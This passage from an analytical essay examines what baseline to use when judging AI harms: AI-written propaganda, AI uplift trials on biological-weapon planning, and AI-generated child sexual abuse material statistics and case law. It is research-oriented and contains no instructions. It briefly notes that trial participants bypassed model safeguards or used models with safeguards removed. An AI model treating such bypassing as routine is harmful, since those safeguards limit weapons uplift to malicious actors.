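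Wack and colleagues also surveyed 880 American adults, using ten articles about Ukraine from each period. Articles from both periods persuaded readers. The earlier ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

The DC Weekly case is good evidence that AI helped the site's operators publish more without losing quality, though something else about the operation may have changed at the same time. It is weaker evidence that AI lets propagandists do without writers, since the site hadn't been paying any. It had been stealing articles, which takes almost no work, so the AI must have saved labour on something else. That may have been choosing stories, because the leaked notes include scores for how newsworthy each source article was.

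Most of these articles were also filler. The site existed to launder more than a dozen invented stories, passing them off as news so that others would repeat them. Tens of thousands of people on social media, as well as members of the US Congress, repeated one about Ukraine's President Zelensky buying luxury yachts. Propagandists were laundering stories before generative AI. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) describes a front for Russian military intelligence whose invented journalists had placed articles in sympathetic publications.

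Publishing 2.4 times as much filler doesn't necessarily do 2.4 times as much harm. The extra filler could make the propaganda more effective by making the site look more like a real newspaper, but the survey found no gain in credibility. The survey was limited, though, because respondents judged the site only from its articles on one subject, not its wider range of topics. The best measure of what AI added would be how far the invented stories spread with and without AI filler around them, but nobody has made that comparison.

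*Propaganda Forensics* (2026) studies a newer case, French articles attributed to the Russian campaign Storm-1516. It compares them with human-written articles from the newspaper group Ouest-France. This comparison can show how the propaganda differs from journalism, for instance in vagueness or missing sources, but not what AI contributed, because human propagandists are also vague and leave out sources.

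### When cheaper writing adds harm

Suppose AI propaganda is exactly as persuasive as human propaganda and much cheaper. An operation that replaces each human-written post with an AI-written one does no more harm than before, because the harm per post stays the same. AI adds harm only if it leads to more posts, brings in new propagandists or helps posts get past moderators.

Musser estimated the cost of a human-written post from reports on Russian operations, which paid writers between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and expected 5 to 25 posts an hour. The average is $0.44 a post, or about $4.4 million for a campaign of ten million posts. *How much money could large language models save propagandists*, Musser's summary of the work for CSET, estimates that a model producing usable text three times out of four would save such a campaign more than $3 million.

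If the propagandists' employer keeps the money saved by using AI, the public sees the same propaganda as before. If the employer spends it on more posts, it also has to pay for more accounts, a cost that Musser's estimate leaves out. The next table shows the effect for a hypothetical campaign with a $100,000 budget, assuming that a human-written post costs $0.44 and an AI-assisted one costs $0.13, a saving of 70%, the maximum in Musser's estimate.

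| Cost of accounts per post | Posts with human writers | Posts with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 185,000 | 435,000 | 135% |
| $1 | 69,000 | 88,000 | 27% |
| $5 | 18,400 | 19,500 | 6% |

Cheaper writing more than doubles the output in the first row but barely changes it in the last, where even free writing would raise output by only 9%.

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* cites estimates that the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg, the best-known Russian operation, had a team of 400 and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height during the 2016 US election. Even at the slowest rate in Musser's sources, five posts an hour, five full-time workers could write that many. Some items were blogs or memes that take longer than a post, and some of the 400 may have worked on other things. Still, if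 these figures are even roughly right, most of the labour went on something other than writing, and the lower rows of the table are more realistic.

Repetition can persuade readers a campaign already has, even if extra posts mostly compete for the same attention, as sceptics about election fakes argue. People are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Campaigns exploited this before AI by posting one human-written message from many accounts, a tactic that *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* calls CopyPasta.

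Copying one human-written message is a demanding baseline, because each extra copy takes no writing. AI can word each copy differently. Musser thinks this makes a campaign harder to detect, since identical text is one of the main signs that accounts are working together, but his cost figures leave this benefit out. Goldstein and colleagues agree, but add that platforms can also look for the fake accounts and websites behind a campaign, which works whoever wrote the text. AI text can also contain clues that expose it, such as the leaked prompts and repeated text that *Propaganda Forensics* found in the French articles.

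Low-cost AI writing matters more for propagandists who had no writers. Without it, a group that couldn't produce a convincing article in English would have published nothing, or something few readers believed. For that group, the relevant figure from Goldstein and colleagues' experiment is nearer the 19-point gain over reading no article than the 4-point shortfall against human-written propaganda.

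The comparison with human writers changes most for conversation, because a human worker has to spend time on every person reached. At the wages Musser collected, a 14-minute chat costs between $0.33 and $2.22 if each worker holds one chat at a time. A million chats would take 112 people a year. A model can hold them all at once, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments it was also more persuasive. An operation that had never tried to persuade people one by one could start.

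It would still need a million people willing to chat about politics with a stranger for that long. Hackenburg's participants were paid to do so. Tappin expects that far fewer people would do this than would watch an ad of 15 or 30 seconds. If a chat is three times as persuasive as an ad, chats have a larger total effect only if more than a third as many people take part as watch the ad. Campaigns and covert operations have reportedly begun to hold such conversations by text. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how often these conversations replace other persuasion and how often they reach people who would otherwise have heard nothing.

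## Web search as the baseline for dangerous knowledge

Without AI, someone who wanted to learn how to make a weapon would start with a search engine. Language models learn mostly from public text, so when a chatbot gives a dangerous answer, people often argue that the answer was already online. The chatbot adds no risk if the answer was online and the person asking would have found and used it anyway.

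There is good evidence that much of this information is online. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports that step-by-step methods were "just a quick internet search away" and that the company found more dangerous material online than it had expected. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, found that worrying answers from two language models generally matched what anyone could find on the internet. One test team said its model saved time but offered nothing that wasn't in the scientific literature.

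Biological attacks are nevertheless very rare. Mouton and colleagues cite a database that lists 36 among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, about one in 5,800, and at least half of the 36 killed nobody. If the information is easy to find and hardly anyone uses it successfully, something else must be stopping people. OpenAI thinks the obstacle is probably a lack of laboratory access or expertise. That is reassuring if a chatbot can only repeat what is online, but less so if it can also supply some of the expertise.

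### Why being online is not enough

Someone who relies on the internet has to find the right source among many wrong ones, combine it with others, spot the errors and then do the practical work. People can fail at any of these steps even with full access to the internet.

All 15 teams in the RAND study had internet access, but experts scored their attack plans from 1.25 to 5.24 on a scale of 1 to 9. The best plan came from a team skilled at bypassing chatbots' safeguards, but its biological part came mainly from careful reading of academic papers. (The team's score is slightly inflated because its plan skipped a final round of discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.) So a diligent reader could do without the model, as the "already online" argument implies, but most teams with the same internet access produced much weaker plans.

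*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about the finding step. People with little biology experience worked on eight sets of on-screen problems, some with access to several leading 2025 models and others with only the internet. The model group did better on seven sets. The exception was a set in which both groups received the published paper containing the key method. There the internet group scored 0.58 and the model group 0.53, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing over the paper removed most of the models' advantage. But they also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this exception is only weak evidence.

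Models can also help people correct mistakes. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), a post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and that a website can't help someone whose work has just gone wrong. But models also make mistakes. RAND's teams had to check one model's answers, and one team thought the checking might have cancelled out the benefit of using the model.

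Web search helps least with the practical work. Unlike the fuel for a nuclear weapon, dangerous biological material often occurs in nature, so governments can't rely on controlling the supply. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* therefore treats laboratory skill as one of the main barriers.

### Trials on paper and on screen

Several uplift trials have tested the argument with control groups that had only the internet. In the RAND study, teams of three researchers played the attackers in one of four scenarios and spent up to seven weeks writing a plan. The main comparison was between four teams with only the internet and eight that also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Plans from the teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough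 to carry out.

One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google, so the study partly measured the model's safeguards. Two extra teams with little knowledge of biology or of chatbots scored lowest and third lowest even though they had a model. No similar team worked with the internet alone, so these scores don't show that the model failed to help.

OpenAI ran a larger trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Experts scored the accuracy of the participants' written answers out of 10. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

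By 2025 the gains were much larger. Anthropic had groups of 8 to 10 contractors write plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded them. The average score was 25% for the group with only the internet, 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% for the group with the more capable Claude Opus 4, or 2.53 times the internet group's score. Every participant still made at least one mistake that counted as a critical failure. Anthropic attributes the difference from RAND's result to two years of progress in the models, which probably explains most of it. But Anthropic had also removed Claude's safeguards, so its participants didn't lose time to refusals.

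The control group's score limits how large the uplift ratio can be. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* points out that Anthropic's threshold for serious concern, a fivefold uplift, would have required a score of 125%. Because the internet group scored 25%, even perfect plans from everyone who had the model would have produced only a fourfold uplift.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times as high. On three of the four question sets with expert scores, novices with models also beat the experts, who had used only the internet. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question, and with more time they might have outscored the novices.

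### The 2026 laboratory trial

The strongest test of the practical step is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five laboratory tasks for eight weeks. Half, chosen at random, had only the internet, while the others also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their usual safety filters. Staff gave safety training but no technical help, and the people who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

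The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people in the internet group did (6.6%), as did four of the 77 in the AI group (5.2%). The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five separate tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded. Even that gap just missed statistical significance.

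Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Active Site, which ran the trial, calls this pattern a "positive trend" in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

The transcripts suggest why the models helped less than in the on-screen trials. The models gave usable instructions for routine procedures but often got specific technical details wrong, and novices couldn't tell. People with AI requested their first materials sooner than the internet group but were about as likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group lost some confidence in the models, while the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them.

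Before this trial, sceptics could say that the evidence of danger came only from written tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* similarly concluded that existing tests were not strong evidence that AI enables amateurs and that physical trials were probably needed. The trial supports the sceptics about novices using mid-2025 models, but it can't support them about the far more capable models of late 2026.

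### What the newest system cards add

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its safety tests of the spring 2026 model, describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates but no weapons background were asked to write a demanding laboratory protocol. Graders looked for 18 possible critical mistakes, any one of which would make the protocol fail. People with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these mistakes and did significantly better than the group with only internet access, which had just six members, but nobody wrote a complete protocol.

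Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help make known weapons but not new ones, and says the model's weaknesses limit its ability to replace scarce experts. Anthropic reached the same judgement on Claude Mythos 5.1, released the same month.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* goes further than any trial result in stating that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". This directly contradicts the "already online" argument. But for Mythos Preview, at least, Anthropic measured uplift against the tools of 2023. A model can easily add a lot to those tools without adding much to what a malicious actor could find now.

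The public also doesn't get the model that these trials test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model, but that Fable, which is open to everyone, has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A trial of a model without safeguards therefore estimates what people could gain by getting past the safeguards. That was not difficult in 2025, when about 90% of the participants with models in Zhang and colleagues' study gave no sign of trouble with them.

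### What the control group can do

The trials differed in whom they tested, how long they allowed and what the control group could use.

| Trial | People | Time allowed | What the control group could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 main teams of researchers | 80 hours each | Internet |
| OpenAI | 50 biologists, 50 students | 5 hours | Internet, with AI banned |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 8 to 10 contractors per group | Up to 2 days | "Basic internet resources" |
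| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Up to 13 hours | Internet, with AI search answers turned off |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | 156 hours | Internet, with known AI tools blocked |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | 28 biologists, 6 of them controls | 16 hours | Internet |

In OpenAI's trial, the biologists gained more than the students, although one would expect novices to gain the most because experts already know much of what a model could tell them. But only the biologists had a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, so their larger gain could have come from their expertise or from that access. Several specialists who tested Mythos Preview found it most helpful on the subjects they knew least about, but one of them warned that people may be worse at noticing errors outside their own field.

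More time can help people with or without AI. Hong and colleagues found that people with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, so a shorter trial might have shown a larger gap at that task. Eight weeks may have been too short for the hardest tasks, which hardly anyone in either group finished.

The comparison changes again if the control group can use an older model. People with Mythos Preview made 2.3 fewer critical mistakes than people with Claude Opus 4.6, and 1.3 fewer than people with the older Opus 4.5. It would be odd for Opus 4.6 to be less helpful than Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 group had four days for its 16 hours while the others had three, which may explain the result, as may chance, since each group had only about ten people. Chance or differences in how Anthropic ran the trials could therefore affect the results about as much as a new model does.

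### When the control group uses AI

Keeping AI out of a control group was fairly easy in early 2024. OpenAI told participants it would disqualify them for using any generative AI, including the experimental AI answers in Google Search, and a supervisor watched the biologists' screens. Search engines now show such answers by default, so Zhang and colleagues' control participants had to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves them out. Their researchers could see who used the models on their own platform, but not whether anyone opened a chatbot elsewhere. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the laptops they provided and on the network.

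Four of the 76 people in Hong and colleagues' internet group admitted to using AI occasionally. If a fraction c of a control group secretly uses the model and gets its full benefit, the measured difference shrinks to (1 − c) times the true one. So even if all four had used AI throughout, the measured difference would have been only about 5% too small. They used it in at most a quarter of their sessions, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

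A bigger problem is that a control group that uses no AI no longer resembles people who search the web in the ordinary way. Zhang and colleagues measured scores of 5% for the web without AI and 17% for the model. Suppose that ordinary searchers, with AI answers switched on, would have scored a hypothetical 12%. The model's uplift is then 12 percentage points over the web without AI, but only 5 points over the web as people now use it. The first figure estimates what AI as a whole has added, and the second estimates what someone gains by moving from a search engine to the model. A company that let its control group use ordinary search would therefore report less uplift, although its model would be no safer.

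### Why "not statistically significant" does not mean "no uplift"

A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. A trial's result may not be significant because the model has no effect or because the trial is too small to detect one. A trial's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real.

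Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. But so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A doubling would have meant nine or ten successes in the AI group against five in the internet group, a gap that chance could easily produce. The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate, so the data are compatible with AI greatly reducing a novice's chance of success and with AI more than doubling it.

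Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less trust than the comparison they had registered in advance. It is still more informative than "no significant difference" because it suggests that a very large effect is unlikely.

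RAND's trial was even smaller. Its published figures imply that the models could have made plans anywhere from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better on the 9-point scale. If the models had improved plans by a full point, a trial of that size would have failed to detect it about half the time.

Whether the improvement in OpenAI's trial was statistically significant depended on how the company analyzed the data. The more comparisons a study makes, the more likely one of them is to appear significant by chance. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, for example, p has to be below 0.005 instead of 0.05. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the improvement would have been significant if the company had tested only total accuracy. Walsh (2024) reports that critics objected mainly to the correction. They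 had a good argument, because the correction reduces false alarms by making real dangers easier to miss, and OpenAI itself wrote that missing a real danger may be far worse than a false alarm.

Small trials that find an effect also tend to exaggerate it, because with 8 to 10 people in a group, only a large gap reaches significance. Claude Opus 4's figure of 2.53 is probably not accurate to two decimal places.

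A trial may find no uplift because novices can do the task with the internet alone, not because the task is beyond them. In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. The tasks were fairly basic, which left the model little room to help.

### Rare successes and severe harm

Almost anyone who asks an unrestricted image generator for a fake nude gets one, so the harm depends mostly on how many people ask and how often. Biological attacks almost always fail, but one success could be a catastrophe, so the probability of success matters more than the number of plans a model helps write.

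Suppose ten groups attempt an attack in a decade, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and a success would kill a million people. The expected number of deaths is 1,000 a decade. If a model doubles each group's chance, it adds another 1,000 expected deaths, although all ten groups would most likely still fail. No uplift trial could detect this directly, because researchers would need about 235,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of noticing a change from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

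Researchers therefore test single steps, where successes are common enough to measure. But an attack may need many steps, and small uncertainties about each one compound. If someone had to complete five independent tasks and AI multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.4, the chance of completing all five would rise more than fivefold. With a multiplier of 0.74, the bottom of Hong and colleagues' range, it would fall to about a fifth of its original value, and with 2.62, the top, it would rise more than a hundredfold. Real tasks aren't independent, because the same careful people tend to succeed at all of them, and nobody's chance can exceed 100%, so the true range is narrower. Even so, it is far too wide to settle the argument.

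The same arithmetic can make almost any fear look serious, since a large enough death toll outweighs a tiny probability. The risk also depends on how many groups try, and the historical record suggests that few do. Anthropic places the danger among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and says its own staff disagree about its size. It also argues that materials and equipment have become easier to get, which would make lack of knowledge a larger share of an attacker's remaining obstacles. If so, the same uplift from a model would add more risk now than when most of the 36 recorded attacks took place.

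## Baselines for AI-generated child sexual abuse material

People were sharing enormous quantities of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) long before AI could generate it. In 2025 the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of CSAM in the US, received 21.3 million reports containing more than 61.8 million files, according to its publication *The Work Never Stops*.

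An analyst can compare a synthetic image with no image at all, with a photograph of real abuse, or with an older kind of fake, such as a drawing or a doctored photograph. If the alternative was no image, the synthetic one can only add harm. If it was a photograph of real abuse, the synthetic one may be less harmful, because nobody had to abuse a child to make it. If it was an older fake, AI has mainly made the fakes more realistic and much easier to produce in bulk.

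The study that Kapoor and colleagues judged complete is *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023), published by the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn. According to the Observatory, the researchers expected content indistinguishable from photographs to be common in the very near future, and they were right. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, writes in *Harm without limits* (2026) that its analysts can often recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the child in it and know that the event never happened.

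### The displacement argument

Some people argue that synthetic images could replace photographs of real abuse, so that offenders would abuse fewer children to meet demand. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, point to the philosophers Moen and Sterri, who considered a version of this argument in 2018, before modern image generators. Ó Ciardha and colleagues found few academics who support it without reservations, but they report that it has caused friction inside technology companies, where some staff see images of fictional children as a lower priority. The argument is also popular with the public. The Critic's *Artificially Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material is not a victimless crime* quotes YouTube comments arguing that anything that keeps offenders away from real children makes the world safer.

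The substitution argument holds only if people look at synthetic images instead of real ones, the drop in demand reduces the production of real ones, and less production means less abuse. American law already relies on the link between demand and production. In 1990 the Supreme Court let Ohio punish people for having abuse photographs at home, partly because this could reduce demand and so production, as the ruling reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) explains. If punishing viewers can protect children by reducing demand, a substitute might too. But many people who abuse children don't do it to supply pictures to anyone, and synthetic images give them no reason to stop.

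The right baseline also differs between users. Suppose that 1,000 people use a generator to make this material, and that without it 300 of them would have looked at photographs of real abuse and 700 at nothing illegal. AI may have reduced the demand for abuse among the 300, but it has introduced the other 700 to this kind of material. Nobody knows the real proportions.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Diamond and others as an example of evidence for displacement. It found that wider access to pornography, including abuse images, coincided with lower rates of sexual crime, including child abuse. But it followed the Czech Republic through the end of communism, when much else was changing, so it can't isolate the effect of the images.

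The evidence that viewing CSAM leads to contact offending has a similar weakness. In 2022 Insoll and colleagues found that people who used CSAM more often, or used more extreme material, were more likely to seek contact with children. Many also feared their own behaviour would escalate. But people with the strongest sexual interest in children would probably both view more and seek more contact, even if viewing had no effect on them. The study is also weak evidence about people who would use only synthetic images.

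So far there has been too little synthetic material to settle the question by checking whether real material declines as synthetic material spreads. The IWF confirmed 63,682 videos as criminal in 2025, according to its *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*, and 3,443 of them, about 5%, were AI-generated. Even if every one of those had replaced a video of real abuse, the resulting drop of about 5% could easily be hidden by ordinary changes in what the IWF finds.

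Ó Ciardha and colleagues conclude that the claim that AI-generated CSAM is harmless is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. They don't rule out that some carefully controlled synthetic material could help certain people avoid offending, provided it neither depicted real children nor drew on images of them, but they want strict research first.

### Which replies rest on evidence

The best-documented reply to the displacement argument is that many of the images show real children. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* reports that investigators identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025, and that the offenders were often people in the child's life. If a neighbour fakes a picture of a girl nobody has abused, her baseline is no image, so the argument does not apply to her. Offenders also make new images of known victims. On one dark-web forum in December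 2025, the IWF found 202 customised models, including some that reproduced the likenesses of identified victims, child actors and young sports stars. For a child who has already escaped her abuser, these images add to the photographs still in circulation.

The IWF's overall counts don't show what share of AI images depict a real child. People were also doctoring photographs of children before AI, so the baseline for fakes of real children should include older methods. British children can use the Report Remove service to get sexual images of themselves taken down. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports in which the child believed the image was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of these images may have been edited without AI. The rise in reports shows that fakes are a growing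 problem for children, but not how much of the increase is due to AI.

Extortion is also a documented harm. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a study by Thorn and NCMEC of reports of children being blackmailed for money. Of the reports where the tactics were clear, 11% involved threats with fabricated sexual images. Without AI, some of those offenders might have edited a picture by hand or bluffed. But AI has weakened what used to be a fairly good defence, refusing to send a nude picture. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused and the offender generated one to use as blackmail.

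The reply about training data is partly factual and partly moral. *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023) describes how David Thiel, a co-author of the 2023 study, found more than 1,000 verified abuse images in a dataset that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5. These images were a tiny part of the dataset, and the model could probably have produced abuse images without them, since Ó Ciardha and colleagues explain that a model can combine what it learned from innocent pictures of children and from adult pornography. So it is hard to show that these images increased the harm the model does. The stronger objection is the moral one, that nobody should use a record of a child's abuse to build a product, whether or not it changes the product. The causal argument is much stronger when offenders have customised a model with pictures of a particular victim,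 because the model couldn't reproduce her likeness without them.

The claim that viewing synthetic images leads people to abuse children would matter most if true, but it has the weakest evidence. Ó Ciardha and colleagues support it with theories of offending, studies of people who used real CSAM, and IWF reports of forum users who discussed sharing AI images as a "gateway" to real ones. The forum posts show what some offenders intend, but not whether sharing AI images has that effect.

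Some people would object to these images even if displacement worked, because they think making sexual images of children is always wrong. Statistics can't confirm or refute that view, and it doesn't need a baseline.

### Image matching and the search for children

Companies and police find much abuse material by matching files against databases of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images already identified. Matching is quick and doesn't require anyone to look at the picture again. It misses new images, so a person or another kind of software has to assess each one. That was already true of new photographs, but a generator can produce any number of new images.

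Before realistic generators, a new photographic image usually meant that a child was being abused and had not yet been found. Now the child may not exist, so investigators have to work out whether the child is real before they can decide how urgent the case is. Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue that this delays help for real children. AI editing can also remove details from a genuine photograph that might have helped police find where it was taken.

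An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a police unit receives 1,000 new photographs a month, each of a different child, and has time to trace 400 of the children, leaving 600 unfound. Then 1,000 synthetic images start arriving each month as well, and the unit can't tell them apart from the photographs. About half of the 400 images it investigates are now synthetic, so it finds only about 200 children, and 800 go unfound. If the synthetic images also displaced some real abuse, they would have to prevent the abuse behind about 225 of the 1,000 photographs to bring the number of unfound children back to 600.

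An AI-generated image that depicts no real child can still harm real children if investigators mistake it for a photograph. Drawings don't have this effect because nobody mistakes them for photographs, which is one of the clearest differences between AI images and older fakes. The size of the harm depends on how well investigators can tell AI images from photographs, so better detection tools would reduce it.

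Companies could help by labelling AI-generated material in their reports, but they rarely do. Of the images and videos reported between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff categorised more than 158,000 as AI-generated. The companies that submitted the reports had labelled only about 11,000.

### What the IWF's counts measure

The IWF's figures for AI-generated CSAM can support almost any rate of growth, depending on the unit and the year used as the baseline.

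| What the IWF counted | Earlier period | Later period | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and videos together | About 7,000 in 2024 | 8,029 in 2025 | 14% |
| Reports containing AI material | 193 in 2024 | 491 in 2025 | 154% |
| Videos | 13 in 2024 | 3,443 in 2025 | 26,385% |
| Still images | 4,512 in 2025 | 6,310 in the first half of 2026 | 40% |

The figure of about 7,000 follows from the 14% increase given in the IWF's *Charity urges for 'zero tolerance' of 'dangerous' AI child sexual abuse* (2026). The report figures come from the IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). One report can lead to a single picture or to hundreds, so reports and images may grow at different rates. The number of images doesn't equal the number of children either, since the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some creators make large sets showing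 the same child.

*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the latest count, 6,310 still images. The 40% compares six months of 2026 with all of 2025, so the monthly rate was about 2.8 times that of 2025. But 2025 was a low year for still images. Nearly all of the roughly 7,000 items from 2024 were stills, so the number of stills seems to have fallen by about a third in 2025, while videos multiplied. The monthly rate in early 2026 was a little under twice that of 2024, which is still a large rise if the IWF counted in the same way throughout.

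The true number of AI-generated images is probably higher than the IWF's count. According to Euronews' *Infinite violations* (2026), the IWF's analysts label an image as AI-generated if it contains obvious mistakes or the victim says it is fake, among other signs. As the generators improve, analysts will miss more AI-generated images and count some of them as real photographs.

The IWF also put 65% of the AI videos in Category A, its most serious classification, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos it saw. If the baseline is an average video of real abuse, a typical AI video depicts something worse, although making it may have hurt nobody. Displacement could reduce the number of children abused and still leave viewers with more extreme material.

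### What NCMEC's counts measure

In the US, the number of reports depends even more on the definition of "AI-related". NCMEC received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. But Amazon's AI division submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and none of Amazon's reports contained information that police could act on.

Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains how reports marked "Generative AI" came to be mistaken for reports of AI-generated images. The form companies use to report suspected CSAM has a single box with that label, which they tick for different reasons. In the first half of 2025 NCMEC received 485,000 reports with the box ticked, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The New York Times reported a flood of AI-generated abuse images, and a press release for a Senate bill cited its article. In January 2026 Bloomberg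 found that Amazon had been scanning data for training its models and reporting files that matched known abuse images. Amazon said that none of the files it had reported were AI-generated. It had also set its scanner to catch as much as possible, so many of the files were probably not CSAM.

Amazon says it told NCMEC in 2024 that its reports would lack the information needed to act on them, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, blames both, because Amazon knew what its reports meant and NCMEC designed the form.

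NCMEC has since published a breakdown, and the meaning of the total depends on which part of it one uses.

| What counts as AI-related | Reports in 2025 | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| Any link to generative AI | 1.5 million | 7% |
| Any link, without Amazon's reports | At least 330,000 | About 1.5% |
| Users who made or possessed AI-generated CSAM | More than 7,000 | 0.03% |

The middle row includes more than 145,000 reports of people using AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, and more than 30,000 of people uploading a file with a text request to try to generate new material. Many of these people presumably had abuse images already. Without AI they would still have had those images, but no AI company would have noticed and reported them. Some of the rise therefore reflects more detection rather than more offending. The same is true of the training-data reports, because the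 photographs were already online before Amazon scanned them.

The figure in the last row is too low to be a good estimate of the problem. It leaves out more than 133,000 reports with no information on how the person had used AI, and people who run an open-weight model on their own computer may never come to a company's attention. Even without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total is about five times the 2024 total, and the IWF's counts have risen too, so the increase is real. Pfefferkorn wrote that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM, and she was right that the headline figure didn't show one. NCMEC's figures can't show how much of the increase consists of newly made images.

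### Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition

American law on synthetic images starts from a 2002 case in which the Supreme Court had to choose a baseline, though it didn't use the word. In 1996 Congress had extended the ban on child pornography to any sexually explicit image that "appears to be" of a minor, including computer-generated ones. A trade association for the adult-film industry challenged the law, and the Court struck down the "appears to be" provision.

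The Court had ruled in 1982 that states could ban sexual images of real children even if they weren't legally obscene. It reasoned that each image was a lasting record of a child's abuse and that selling such images gave people a motive to make more. In the 2002 opinion, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that a virtual image "records no crime and creates no victims by its production", so neither reason applied.

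The government argued that offenders would use virtual images to seduce children, that the images would whet their appetites, and that prosecutors would struggle to prove that a photograph was real. Kennedy rejected these arguments mostly on principle. He wrote that the state can't ban lawful speech just because it might encourage a crime or resembles unlawful speech. These reasons would apply even if the government had good evidence of the harm.

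The government also argued that virtual images sustained the trade in real ones. Kennedy called this "somewhat implausible" and replied with the displacement argument that, if the two were identical, the illegal images would be "driven from the market by the indistinguishable substitutes". Nobody had evidence for this prediction about behaviour. Synthetic images are now often indistinguishable from photographs, yet most of what the IWF finds is still real. But Kennedy assumed that the substitute would be legal. Britain bans both, and American law punishes people who distribute obscene synthetic images, so offenders have had less reason to switch than he expected.

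The Court did not rule on doctored photographs of real children, which the 1996 law banned in a separate provision that nobody had challenged. Kennedy remarked that these were closer to real abuse images because they affected the interests of real children. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but warned that technology might one day make it impossible to prove that a photograph showed a real child. He thought the government should be free to try a narrower ban if that happened.

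### American courts since 2002

In 2003 Congress created an offence that covers only obscene images, including drawings, and applies even if the child doesn't exist. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (Counsel Stack), a federal appeals court upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images of children, because the First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity whether the children are real or fictional.

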